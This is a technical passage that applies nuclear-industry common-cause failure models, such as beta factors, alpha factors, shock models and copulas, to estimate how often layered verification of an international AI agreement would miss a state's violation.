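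Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems for industrial plants know this problem. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a Norwegian method that adjusts the beta factor (β) according to how many channels must agree. *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis* (Nero, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports that the IEC 61508 standard multiplies its base β by 1.5 for two-of-three systems.

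Requiring a second alarm is meant to reduce false accusations, but false alarms can have shared causes too. An unusual but permitted workload might make both network traffic and power readings look suspicious, or a faulty update might corrupt two devices at once. If false alarms are independent, requiring a second one cuts the false accusation rate about twentyfold. The reduction is about twelvefold at β = 0.1 and less than fourfold at 0.5, and it disappears if the layers always raise false alarms together. Under the one-alarm rule, correlated false alarms help a compliant prover a little, because three alarms in the same reporting period lead to one accusation instead of three. The Fréchet bounds for "at least one" alarm put the false accusation rate under this rule between 5% and 15%, whatever the dependence.

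The table uses the same β for misses and false alarms, but the two can differ. If the layers share blind spots but raise false alarms for unrelated reasons, requiring a second alarm loses few detections and prevents many false accusations. If they have separate blind spots but raise false alarms for the same reasons, requiring a second alarm loses many detections and protects the prover very little. To recommend a rule, an analyst therefore needs separate estimates of dependence for misses and for false alarms. Designers of shutdown systems already count both kinds of error. Lundteigen (2007) says the PDS method has two main aims, to quantify how often a safety system is unable to act and how much production a plant loses, partly to false activations.

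If the six unequal layers failed independently, a rule that requires two alarms would fail to act on about 1.7% of violations. That is twenty times the figure for a one-alarm rule but well below the 10% that the tap alone would miss.

### Reporting a range

A single combined detection probability hides the most important assumption, which is how the layers depend on each other. Ferson and colleagues argue that when an analyst has no information about dependence, "the default should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption". Making no assumption gives an interval, and narrowing it requires evidence. For an AI agreement, a report could give the joint miss probability for each subgoal under several stated assumptions about dependence, with the independent figure at one end. The table does this for the two subgoals above, assuming that one alarm suffices and that the layers are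 not negatively dependent.

| Assumption about dependence | Joint miss, undeclared work in a declared data centre | Joint miss, hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|
| All layers independent | 0.084% | 2.1% |
| A shared cause behind a tenth of the best layer's misses | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Technical and personnel groups independent of each other, dependence within each unknown | up to 5% | up to 20% |
| Dependence unknown throughout | up to 10% | up to 40% |

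The headline figure should come from the weaker subgoal, so on these assumptions the regime would detect between 60% and 97.9% of violations. Uncertainty about the individual layers widens the range further. If the analyst knew only that the tap's miss probability lay between 0.05 and 0.2, the upper limit for the declared data centre would rise from 10% to 20%. A prover that can rehearse its evasion may push the true miss probabilities towards the top of their ranges.

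A government can still make some decisions with a range this wide. If it thinks a 60% chance of exposure would deter its rival, it doesn't need to know how dependent the layers are, but if it insists on 95%, it does. To reach 95% under the beta factor model, in which a shared cause disables all the layers at once, that cause could account for no more than about 8% of the cases in which chip tracing fails to reveal a hidden data centre.

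## Alpha factors and multiple Greek letters for partly shared failures

In the beta factor model, a cause disables either one layer or all of them, but many real causes disable more than one layer without disabling all. If the network tap and the power sensors run the same faulty firmware, but the chips sign their records with different code, the fault disables the tap and the sensors while the chips' attestation still works. An analyst using the beta factor could overstate the danger by counting the fault as a failure of all three layers, or understate it by counting two unrelated failures.

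Common-cause failures in nuclear plants are often partial. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* (2025) covers 341 common-cause events at US reactors between 1989 and 2021. In 74 of them, every component in the group failed completely. In the other 267, some components survived or analysts gave the event less than full weight.

Most US plant risk assessments therefore use one of two models that allow for partial failures, the alpha factor model or the multiple Greek letter model. Both describe the same probabilities, but they start from different ratios.

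### Counting failures by how many layers they reach

The alpha factor α_k is the fraction of a group's failure events that disable exactly k of its components. For verification, an event is one cause that makes one or more layers miss a violation. A group of three layers has three alpha factors, which add up to 1.

NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's guidelines on modelling common-cause failures, gives generic values for a group of three components: α1 = 0.950, α2 = 0.0242 and α3 = 0.0258. Suppose 1,000 miss events followed these proportions. About 950 would disable one layer, 24 would disable two and 26 would disable all three. Counting one miss for each disabled layer, the total would be about 1,076 misses, or 359 per layer. Each layer's misses include all 26 triple events, so about 7.2% of them come from a cause that disables the whole group. If each layer misses one violation in ten, the probability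 that a shared cause makes all three miss the same violation is about 0.0072.

The general formula does the same bookkeeping. Let Q_k be the probability of a cause that disables one particular set of k layers and no others. If the alpha factors come from tests of all the layers at once, then

Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × p

Here m is the number of layers, p is the miss probability of each, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The term α_t is α1 + 2α2 + … + mα_m, the average number of layers that an event disables. With the generic values it is 1.0758, and at p = 0.1 the formula gives

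- Q1 = 0.0883 for a cause that disables one particular layer;
- Q2 = 0.00225 for a cause that disables one particular pair;
- Q3 = 0.0072 for a cause that disables all three.

As a check, each layer belongs to two pairs, so its total miss probability should be Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3, which is 0.1.

There are three main ways for all the layers to miss the same violation.

| Route to a joint miss | Formula | Probability |
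|---|---|---|
| One cause disables all three layers | Q3 | 0.0072 |
| One cause disables two layers and the third misses separately | 3Q1Q2 | 0.0006 |
| All three layers miss separately | Q1³ | 0.0007 |
| Total | | 0.0085 |

The three layers would detect about 99.15% of violations. Most of the remaining risk comes from causes that disable all three. Causes that disable only two contribute little when a single alarm is enough, because the surviving layer still detects 90% of violations.

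### Testing layers together or one at a time

The formula changes if engineers test the components at different times, a practice called staggered testing. A shared flaw then has more chances to show up. Suppose inspectors stage a violation for the tap one month, the sensors the next and attestation the month after. Whenever a layer misses, they immediately test the others. They have one chance per cycle to discover a flaw confined to the tap, but three chances to discover a flaw that affects every layer. Causes that disable k layers will be overrepresented in the record by a factor of k, and the formula has to remove that excess:

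Q_k = [1 / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × α_k × p

With the same alpha factors and p = 0.1, this gives Q1 = 0.095, Q2 = 0.00121 and Q3 = 0.00258. The joint miss probability is 0.0038, less than half the figure from the simultaneous formula.

A real violation challenges all the layers at once, so a simultaneous test resembles it more closely than a staggered test does. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, describes simultaneous tests as a good surrogate for an unplanned demand on every component. If an alpha factor is meant to be the fraction of events that would disable k layers during a real violation, the formula for simultaneous testing is the right one.

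But the formula has to match the kind of testing that produced the alpha factors. If they came from staggered tests, the staggered formula is correct, and the resulting Q_k still applies to a violation that meets every layer at once. The error comes from using values from one kind of testing in the other's formula. The test schedule affected β in the same way.

US plants test emergency diesel generators one at a time, and after a failure the operators have to follow up on the other generator within 24 hours. The record that Degonish uses contains about 145 single failures to start and one failure of a complete pair, which is listed in the database as caused by an inadequate procedure. The formula for staggered testing implies that 0.7% of a generator's failures to start are shared with its partner. The formula for simultaneous testing would give 1.4% from the same record.

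The final probabilities in the paper do not show this difference. The paper gives the probability that both generators fail to start as 1.91 × 10^-5 under the simultaneous formula and 1.93 × 10^-5 under the staggered one. The first figure appears to leave out the factor k, which is 2 for a pair. Including it gives 3.8 × 10^-5, about twice the staggered result, as the theory predicts.

For most other equipment, the analyst has to guess which test schedule applied, because a single plant may use both and the industry's failure records generally do not show which one revealed a given event. Degonish notes that the generic values in current use also mix test schemes. Someone who borrows generic values for an AI agreement could therefore justify either 0.0038 or 0.0085. The higher figure is safer, and AI verifiers could avoid the problem by recording how they carried out each test.

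### The same numbers in Greek letters

The multiple Greek letter model uses conditional probabilities. For three layers there are two of them:

- β is the probability that a cause which disables one layer also disables at least one other;
- γ is the probability that a cause which disables two layers also disables the third.

A fourth layer would add δ, the probability that a cause that has disabled three layers also disables the fourth, and each further layer would add another parameter. Here β has a slightly wider meaning than in the beta factor model, because it includes causes that disable only part of the group.

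For three layers the probabilities are

Q1 = (1 − β)p

Q2 = ½β(1 − γ)p

Q3 = βγp

The half in the second line is there because a given layer can share a failure with either of two partners. To convert alpha factors from simultaneous tests into Greek letters, count layer misses instead of events:

β = (2α2 + 3α3) / α_t = 0.1258 / 1.0758 ≈ 0.117

γ = 3α3 / (2α2 + 3α3) = 0.0774 / 0.1258 ≈ 0.615

At p = 0.1, these give Q2 = 0.00225 and Q3 = 0.0072, as before, so the joint miss probability is 0.0085. Under the staggered formula, the same alpha factors would convert to β = 0.05 and γ = 0.516.

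Setting γ to 1 turns the model back into the beta factor model, since every shared cause then disables all three layers. With β still at 0.117, the joint miss probability rises to 0.0124. Treating every shared failure as total would therefore overstate the risk by nearly half.

If the verifier requires two alarms, the beta factor model is too optimistic, because a cause that disables only two layers is enough to stop the verifier from acting. With the generic alpha factors, it would fail to act on about 3.6% of violations, compared with 3.3% in the beta factor model with the same β. The beta factor model therefore deserves its reputation for pessimism only when one surviving component is enough.

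Alpha factors are easier to estimate from records because an analyst can count events directly. In the Greek letter model, one triple event appears as three component failures, and an analyst who treats them as three separate observations will be overconfident. The Greek letters may be more useful for asking experts. An engineer can probably give a better answer to "If a flaw defeats the tap and the sensors, how often would it also defeat attestation?" than to "What share of all miss events disable exactly three layers?"

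### When only some layers share a cause

Both models assume that the group is symmetric, meaning that every layer has the same miss probability and every pair is equally likely to fail together. This assumption poorly describes a regime that combines electronic devices with whistleblowers, but it keeps the number of unknowns small. Without it, three layers would require seven probabilities, one for each set of layers that a cause could disable, and six layers would require 63.

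Suppose the tap and the sensors each miss 10% of violations, and a tenth of those misses come from faulty firmware that disables both. A whistleblower programme misses 60% of violations, and the firmware has no effect on it. The analyst can model the two devices as one common-cause group and multiply by the whistleblower figure:

joint miss = (0.01 + 0.09²) × 0.6 = 0.0109

The figure would be 0.006 if all three layers were independent, and 0.0148 if the shared cause also silenced the whistleblowers. A prover might bring about the second case by using a small, loyal team to carry out the violation and tamper with both devices.

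The better the third layer is, the more it matters whether the shared cause reaches it. If the whistleblower programme missed only 10% of violations, the probability that all three layers miss a violation would be 0.0018 if the shared cause affected only the two devices, and 0.0107 if it disabled all three layers. An effective personnel layer therefore offers more protection against a shared technical flaw, as long as it has no cause of failure in common with the devices.

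Reactor analysts also have to decide which components belong in a group. Some of the NRC's plant models placed the same generator in several overlapping groups to avoid underestimating shared failures. One plant had seven such groups for five generators. Overlapping groups count the same risk more than once, so in its 2025 guidance the NRC tells modellers to put redundant components into one group where possible, and it addresses systems shared by two reactors separately. For the plant with five generators, each reactor's model should have a single group containing that reactor's generators and a backup available to both reactors.

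The guidance generally groups redundant components together if analysts use the same failure data for each of them, and separates them if they are different enough to need separate data. A different manufacturer is not sufficient evidence of a different design. Under this rule, a whistleblower programme would never share a group with a tap. The tap and the sensors would probably be in separate groups too, since they measure different things and would have different miss probabilities.

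That could hide the firmware they share. The NRC had a similar case in 1998, when the same kind of shaft-seal packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one plant. The agency still advises against routinely modelling such shared parts, because too few events exist to estimate the parameters, and says analysts should treat the omission as a source of uncertainty.

Modeling a known shared part explicitly is better than including its failures in an alpha factor. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, say that when the failure of a digital control system can disable equipment across a plant, analysts should represent that dependency explicitly in the plant's logic model. A treaty analyst could likewise draw the firmware as a separate item connected to both the tap and the sensors.

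### Whether nuclear values would transfer

NUREG/CR-5485 says that common-cause events rarely affect diverse components (those that differ in design or in how they work). This suggests that α2 and α3, like β, should be lower for diverse verification layers than for identical pumps.

Evidence from neighbouring reactors also suggests that the shared alpha factors are lower when equipment is further apart. Of the 341 events in the NRC review, the analysts found only ten that affected similar components in two reactors at the same site. As an interim measure, the agency recommends multiplying the shared alpha factors by 0.1 when a group spans two reactors. This lowers the probability of losing all four generators in a group of four from 4.6 × 10^-5 to 4.6 × 10^-6. The search probably missed some cases, because the database records events reactor by reactor, and the analysts could not identify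 cases where each reactor had a single failure from the same cause.

Six of the ten events involved strainers, which filter the cooling water. Debris or ice in the water can block the strainers of both reactors at once, even if the machinery behind them is separate. AI verification layers may depend on one another similarly. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the signed records, sampled traffic and power readings would all be compared with the prover's declaration. If the prover can declare a permitted workload that closely resembles the forbidden one, the evidence from all three technical layers may match the declaration. This would raise the alpha factors even if the devices had no parts in common.

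Values also vary a good deal within the nuclear industry. Ma and colleagues report that estimates based on pumps or generators alone start 40–70% below the generic value, while those for strainers start two to three times higher. The differences narrow but do not disappear once analysts add the failure record for a particular kind of equipment. The generic values from NUREG/CR-5485 are also high by current standards. They imply that 5% of events in a group of three are shared, whereas the current NRC values for four generators failing while running add up to 1.3%.

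The table shows how the joint miss probability for three layers, each with a miss probability of 0.1, changes if an analyst scales both shared alpha factors and adjusts α1 so that the factors still sum to 1. Multiplying the shared factors by 0.1 corresponds to the NRC's adjustment for separate reactors, and multiplying them by 3 roughly matches the ratio between strainers and generic components.

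| Shared alpha factors | Joint miss, simultaneous formula | Joint miss, staggered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Generic values × 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 |
| Generic values | 0.0085 | 0.0038 |
| Generic values × 3 | 0.0206 | 0.0093 |

Detection therefore ranges from 97.9% to about 99.9%, and nothing guarantees that the true value for a treaty lies inside that range.

Alpha factors are ratios, and the components they are estimated from fail far less often than verification layers would. Degonish uses a failure probability of 0.00222 for a generator that has to start. A layer with a miss probability of 0.1 would fail 45 times as often. Using the generator's alpha factors for that layer would mean assuming that shared causes are also 45 times as common. That could be far too pessimistic if most misses come from weak signals that affect each layer separately, or too optimistic if the same violations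 are hard for every layer to detect. As with β, estimating the probability of the shared causes directly would be safer.

### Separate alpha factors for separate causes

An overall alpha factor averages over causes that spread very differently. Wear inside one pump is weak evidence that the pump beside it will fail, but a flood threatens both. O'Connor and Mosleh proposed extending the alpha factor model to treat causes separately, and the NRC has since developed estimates for five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other.

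The analyst uses the same arithmetic but calculates the fractions within each group. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an overall α2 of 0.0107, compared with 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes. All three exceed the overall figure because it is an average weighted by the number of failures in each group, and the remaining causes bring it down.

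These estimates are meant for judging an incident after it happens. If a plant loses one pump to a maintenance error, the NRC wants to know how likely the same error was to disable the others, and failures from floods have little bearing on that. A verifier would face the same question after discovering that the tap missed a staged violation. If the cause was an unlucky sample of the traffic, the other layers probably still work, but a flaw in shared signing software would be a reason to check them all immediately.

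The difficulty is assigning causes reliably. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, point out that the database allows only one cause for each event. They repeat an example from NRC guidance in which humidity from a steam leak stopped a pump because a maintenance crew had not sealed the control cabinet. An analyst could reasonably file this under either environment or human error, and the choice changes both alpha factors. The reviewers also found events for which the shared-failure record and the records of the individual failures gave different causes.

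Dividing a small record by cause leaves very little data in each group. Wishart and colleagues calculate that about a quarter of the cause-specific entries have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle estimate. For 5% of entries, the error factor is above 10,000. They recommend dropping the entries above 20 and using another method, such as expert judgement, where an analyst still needs a value. They work for an electricity industry research institute and a reactor supplier, so they have an interest in how the NRC scores incidents, but estimates this uncertain would be of little use to anyone.

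Their most relevant figure for AI verification is for extreme environmental stress, such as a surge of debris into the water intake. For a group of two, α2 is 0.219 for these causes and 0.0205 for all causes together. If two verification layers each miss 10% of violations, the simultaneous formula gives a joint miss probability of 4.0% with the higher value and 1.3% with the lower one.

Wishart and colleagues argue that alpha factor data should exclude such failures. The stress that threatens the plant also disables the equipment meant to protect it, so analysts should model the failures as a consequence of that stress. A deliberate violation may be similar, because the prover who creates the need for detection can also attack several layers at once. If so, the average alpha factor for ordinary faults would be the wrong number to use, even if it had been estimated carefully.

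Cause-specific values remain secondary in US practice for now. Ma and colleagues say analysts at the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory prefer values based on broad component types, which they consider less uncertain. They planned to use these types as the starting point for the next five-yearly update, scheduled for 2026 and covering failures from 2011 to 2025.

That update will have less data than earlier ones. US plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but about three a year between 2017 and 2020. Only two of the 13 events in the later period disabled a whole group. Ma and colleagues warn that the lack of failures will make the parameters increasingly hard to estimate and may require a new method.

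Some reactor analysts already rely less on failure counts. *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that analysts of Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors still normally used the beta factor, with values from a structured assessment called the Unified Partial Method.

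## Shock models and copulas

The alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models give a probability for each size of shared failure but leave out the event that causes it. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, call them non-shock models for this reason. A shock model includes an event that strikes the whole group with a frequency the analyst must estimate, and each component then either survives or fails. For verification layers, the shock could be a bad firmware update, a stolen signing key or a new technique available to the prover.

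### The binomial failure rate model

William Vesely proposed the best-known shock model in 1977, and Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, worked out how to fit it to data. Each component fails on its own at a constant rate. Shocks also arrive at a constant rate, and after a shock each component fails with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, so the number of failures from a shock follows a binomial distribution.

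A verification layer either reveals a violation or misses it, so the rates become probabilities. Let μ be the chance that a shock is affecting the layers when a violation occurs, and let h be the chance that the shock disables any one layer. The chance that it disables all m layers is then

μh^m

Each extra layer multiplies this by h. In the beta factor model, the shared term stays the same however many layers there are.

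Kelly and Hemphill (1988) report in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events* that Atwood found this model underestimated how often every component failed, so he added lethal shocks, which disable the whole group. If ω is the probability of a lethal shock, the chance that shocks disable every layer is about μh^m + ω. Signoret and Leroy (2020) note in *Dependent and Common Cause Failures* that the model reduces to the beta-factor model when all shocks are lethal.

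In the table, each layer misses 10% of violations, and shared causes account for two of those ten percentage points.

| How the shared causes act | Joint miss, three layers | Joint miss, six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Every shared cause disables all layers (β = 0.2) | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| A shock accompanies 4% of violations and disables each layer half the time | 0.68% | 0.10% |
| A lethal shock accompanies 1% of violations and an ordinary shock 2% | 1.37% | 1.05% |

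Going from three layers to six cuts joint misses nearly sevenfold if no shock is lethal, but by less than a quarter if half of the shared part is lethal. The value of a fourth, fifth or sixth layer therefore depends mostly on ω, the probability of a lethal shock, and such a shock may never have occurred.

It is also hard to estimate h, because many shocks leave no trace. Suppose h is 0.1 and there are three layers. Of 1,000 shocks, 729 disable nothing, 243 disable one layer, 27 disable two and one disables all three. An analyst who looks only at the 28 multiple failures will find that 68% of the layers failed in them, nearly seven times the true h. Atwood's estimator corrects for the missing shocks. For three components it is

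h = 3(s − 2n) / (2s − 3n)

where n is the number of multiple failures and s is the total number of components that failed in them. With n = 28 and s = 57, it gives 0.1. But the answer depends heavily on the single triple failure. Without it, the estimate would be zero, even though 27 shared failures had occurred, and a second triple failure would raise it to 0.18.

Single failures could help if the analyst knew which ones came from shocks. Atwood doubted that analysts could tell this from failure reports. He asked whether "dirt in valve" described a separate failure or a shared cause that happened to reach only one valve. Another report suggested that 96 control rods had failed to insert fully because oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood did not believe this was a coincidence and assumed an unrecognised common cause.

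### Marshall and Olkin's fatal shocks

The binomial model is a special case of an older and more general one. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, considered a system of two components and three independent streams of fatal shocks. One stream kills the first component, one kills the second and one kills both. If the rates are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₁₂, the probability that the first component survives past time s and the second past time t is

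P(X > s and Y > t) = exp[−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t)]

Because one shock can disable both components, there is a nonzero probability that they fail at exactly the same moment. Marshall and Olkin's example is a jet engine that explodes and destroys the engine beside it.

The model describes how long devices last, so it suits devices that can fail unnoticed between inspections. Suppose that a tap and a power sensor each suffer separate failures at a rate of 0.09 a year, and that a shared cause disables both at a rate of 0.01 a year. After a year without inspection, the chance that both have failed is 1.7%, compared with 0.9% if devices with the same individual failure rates were independent. If inspectors come ten times a year and repair any failures they find, the chance at the end of each interval is 0.11%, compared with 0.01% under independence. Inspecting more often therefore cuts this chance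 by a factor of 16, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would expect a factor of about 90.

Marshall and Olkin also show that shared shocks raise the chance that both components survive by exactly as much as they raise the chance that both fail. This makes detection worse for a verifier that acts on a single alarm, since it loses detection only when both devices are down. Shared shocks slightly help a verifier that needs both devices to agree, because coinciding failures leave more time when both are working.

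Marshall and Olkin arrived at the same distribution when they let each shock disable a component only with some probability. We therefore can't tell from records of when two devices failed whether the shared shocks are rare and fatal or frequent and weak. The difference would matter to a treaty designer, who might prevent a rare event such as a stolen key but could only harden devices against frequent small shocks.

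With more components, the model has a separate stream of shocks for every set that could fail together, so six layers again give 63 unknowns. Karlis (2003), in *ML Estimation for Multivariate Shock Models via an EM Algorithm*, says practitioners had rarely applied multivariate models of this kind, mainly because they were so hard to fit numerically.

### A hidden capability as the shock

The most worrying shock to an AI agreement may be one that nobody notices. A prover could acquire a capability that weakens every layer without physically breaking any device. The three technical layers might be weakened by a way to forge signed records while making a forbidden run's traffic and power use resemble permitted work. Weakening all six layers would require a broader capability, perhaps including automated research that a handful of loyal staff could supervise.

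Assume there is a 5% chance that the prover has such a capability. If it does, each layer misses 80% of violations. If it doesn't, each layer misses 6.3%. Assume also that the layers are independent once it is settled whether the capability exists. Each layer's overall miss probability is still about 10%:

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 ≈ 0.10

The joint miss for three layers is

0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.026

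and for six layers it is

0.05 × 0.8⁶ + 0.95 × 0.063⁶ ≈ 0.013

If the layers were independent, the joint miss probability would be 0.001 for three layers and 0.000001 for six. Nearly all of the risk comes from the 5% of cases in which the capability exists, where each extra layer removes only a fifth of the remaining misses. Reaching 0.001 therefore takes eighteen layers instead of three.

No single beta factor reproduces these results. An analyst would need a β of about 0.31 for two layers, 0.25 for three and 0.13 for six. A value fitted to two layers would therefore be too pessimistic for six.

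Ordinary testing could miss the problem. If the testers who stage violations lack the capability, they will measure a miss rate of 6.3% in each layer and a joint miss probability of 0.00025 for three layers. They would then report a detection rate of 99.975%, when the true rate is 97.4%. If a violation that got past all three layers later came to light, the verifier should raise its probability that the prover has the capability from 5% to 99%, and it would have reason to distrust its earlier clean reports.

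A layer that the capability does not affect greatly reduces the joint miss probability. If one of three layers misses 10% of violations whether or not the capability exists, the joint miss probability falls from 0.026 to 0.0036, compared with 0.013 for six affected layers. If one such capability in ten defeated every layer, about 0.5% of violations would escape however many layers the verifier added.

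Signoret and Leroy call this kind of link a lineage dependency. Their example is a set of components from one bad batch, all with a higher failure rate than the analyst assumed. They recommend treating it as uncertainty about the components' shared failure rate, as the calculation above does. For ordinary non-lethal shocks, they suggest assuming that quadruple failures are less than a tenth as common as double ones, because nobody has observed a quadruple failure from an unidentified cause of this kind. That assumption would be badly wrong here, because when each of six layers misses 80% of the time, exactly four misses are sixteen times as likely as exactly two.

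### Copulas

All these models start from a cause. A copula describes only the pattern of dependence, so an analyst can use one without knowing what links the layers. The basis is a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959. It states that any joint distribution can be separated into the individual distributions and a function that joins them, which Sklar named the copula. In symbols,

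F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

Here F is the joint distribution, F₁ to Fₙ are the individual distributions, and C is the copula. If the individual distributions are continuous, C is unique.

To apply this to verification, suppose that each layer gives every violation a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A layer with a miss probability of 0.1 has its threshold at the score that one violation in ten falls below. The joint miss is the chance that all the scores fall below their thresholds, which is

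joint miss = C(p₁, …, pₙ)

If the layers are independent, C multiplies its inputs. At the other extreme, C returns the smallest of them, which is the upper Fréchet bound. The cases of interest lie between these two, and the analyst has to choose a function C to represent them.

People often choose a copula by its shape and then tune it to match a measure of correlation, commonly Kendall's tau. For two violations picked at random, tau is the probability that the tap and the sensors agree on which one looks more suspicious, minus the probability that they disagree. A tau of 0.2 means that they agree 60% of the time, which seems like a weak correlation.

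Two widely used families are the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, each with one parameter, θ. When all n layers have the same miss probability p, the formulas are

Clayton: C = (np^−θ − n + 1)^(−1/θ), with θ = 2τ/(1 − τ)

Gumbel: C = p^(n^(1/θ)), with θ = 1/(1 − τ)

At a tau of 0.2, θ is 0.5 for Clayton and 1.25 for Gumbel. If six layers each miss 10% of violations, the probability that all six miss the same violation is about 0.0051 under Clayton and about 0.000064 under Gumbel. These results differ by a factor of 80, although the individual miss probabilities and the rank correlation are the same. The table adds the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the multivariate normal distribution.

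| Copula, tau = 0.2 | Two layers | Three layers | Six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.018 | 0.0039 | 0.000064 |
| Gaussian | 0.022 | 0.0072 | 0.00080 |
| Clayton | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.0051 |

### Tail dependence

Kendall's tau measures how strongly the layers are linked across the whole range of scores, including violations that every layer catches easily, but a joint miss depends only on the lowest scores. Tail dependence measures the link among those scores. It is the probability that one layer gives a violation an extremely low score when another layer has done so, in the limit as the share of scores counted as extremely low shrinks to zero.

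As the layers' miss rates approach zero, the chance that a second layer misses a violation the first has missed approaches 25% under a Clayton copula with a Kendall's tau of 0.2. Under a Gumbel copula with the same tau it approaches zero, because Gumbel dependence is strongest at high scores, which belong to obvious violations. The difference grows as the layers improve. When each layer misses 10% of violations, the chance is 35% under Clayton and 18% under Gumbel. When each misses 0.1%, it is 26% under Clayton and 0.6% under Gumbel. The beta-factor model resembles Clayton in that this chance never falls below β.

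The joint miss probability depends on the direction of the scores as well as the copula family. If the analyst reverses the scores, so that high values mean a violation looks innocent, the Gumbel copula makes the misses strongly dependent. The probability that all six layers miss a violation then rises from 0.000064 to 0.014, nearly three times the Clayton figure, although tau is unchanged.

Measuring how often two layers both miss would be better than measuring tau, but pairwise rates do not determine how often larger groups miss together, as Samanta and Mitra's model showed. For two layers, a beta factor of 0.1 and a Gumbel copula with a tau of 0.2 both give a joint miss probability of about 0.018. For six layers, the beta factor gives 0.010 and the copula gives 0.000064.

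Finance offers a well-known example of the danger. In 2000 David Li, a quantitative analyst, proposed using the Gaussian copula to model how companies' defaults coincide, and the method spread to securities backed by large pools of loans. After the 2008 crisis, critics pointed out that the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. It can thus badly understate the chance that large numbers of borrowers default together.

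Defenders of the method reply that calibration was partly at fault, since users took their inputs from years when house prices were rising and defaults were rare. The figures for verification layers partly support this reply. A tau of 0.2 corresponds to a Gaussian correlation of about 0.31. Raising that correlation to 0.5 increases the probability that all six layers miss a violation from 0.0008 to 0.0042, close to the Clayton figure. But the analyst would need a reason to choose 0.5 and, unlike the lenders, has no history of failures from which to estimate it. A correlation that fits when each layer misses 10% of violations will also become too optimistic as the layers improve.

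### How the estimators perform on sparse data

Working at Los Alamos National Laboratory for the NRC, Kelly and Hemphill tested how well analysts could estimate the true probabilities from limited records. Real data were too scarce to show which method was right, so they generated artificial failure histories from known rates and compared each method's estimates with the true values. They ran 1,000 histories for each combination of settings. The groups had three, five or nine components, and the chance that a shock disabled each component was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Operating time ranged from 10,000 to a million hours, and the simulations were run both with and without lethal shocks.

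In one sparse setting with three components, 762 of the 1,000 histories contained no common-cause failure. The version of the binomial estimator that set lethal shocks aside but had no data on the causes of single failures produced an estimate for only 12 histories.

The first simulation generated failures from the binomial model. With three components, nearly all the methods that gave an answer performed acceptably. With five or nine, the binomial estimators were best at estimating very small probabilities, provided the analyst could identify the lethal shocks and knew which single failures came from shocks. These estimators could extrapolate from double failures to combinations that had never occurred. A method that counts events of each size, which Kelly and Hemphill call the basic parameter method, returned zero for those combinations.

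The beta-factor model was far too pessimistic for the larger groups. In the worst cases, it overestimated the chance of losing every component by a factor of several thousand for groups of five and about 100 million for groups of nine.

The second simulation broke the binomial model's assumptions by adding extra failures of two, three and all five components. The simplest binomial estimators then underestimated the chance of losing all five by a factor of about five. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a verifier, because losing every component corresponds to a joint miss. Identifying lethal shocks separately removed the underestimate. The beta factor still overestimated the same probability about fortyfold, while direct counting was almost unbiased.

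The third simulation pooled records from three plants with different rates. Every method greatly overestimated the risk at the plant with the fewest failures. At the plant where each shock had a 90% chance of disabling any given component, all the binomial estimators again put the chance of losing all five components at about a fifth of its true value. A treaty analyst who averaged over several provers could make both errors, overstating the danger from an ordinary prover and understating it for one whose methods affect nearly every layer.

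Kelly and Hemphill recommend the beta factor for preliminary screening and direct counting where there are enough data. Where there are too few data for counting, they would use the binomial model, provided it fits and the analyst can classify the shocks. The enormous errors they report for the beta factor come from components that rarely fail, and would not carry over to verification layers. If every layer misses 10% of violations, no sensible estimate of the share missed by all layers can exceed 10%. In the earlier example with non-lethal shocks, the beta factor estimate was three times too high for three layers and twenty times too high for six.

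### Whether the extra parameters are worth having

Besides each layer's miss probability, the beta-factor model needs one parameter, the binomial model with lethal shocks needs three, and a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair of six layers needs fifteen. Signoret and Leroy favour models with few parameters, because data are scarce and analysts must fill each gap with another assumption. They also like that the shock model still needs only three parameters as the group grows. A review for Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, instead prefers a General Multiple Failure Rate Model, which gives each size of multiple failure its own rate.

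Both sides of this disagreement can use reactor records. *Distributions for Binomial Failure Rate Parameters* (Atwood, 1987) tabulates the uncertainty in the binomial model's four basic parameters, using event reports that US plants had filed. No such reports exist for AI verification, so adding parameters to a model would not by itself make it more accurate.

For three layers, a beta factor with a wide range is probably enough, since an error of a factor of a few in the joint miss probability is small compared with the uncertainty in β. For six layers, the choice of model matters more. A shock model is then more practical than a copula because an intelligence analyst can at least discuss how likely a rival is to have a certain capability and which layers it would weaken, whereas few people could meaningfully estimate the θ of a Clayton copula. If the probability of the hidden capability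 is between 1% and 20%, and the miss probabilities with and without it stay as before, the joint miss probability for six layers is between 0.3% and 5.2%.

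## When the failures are caused by an adversary

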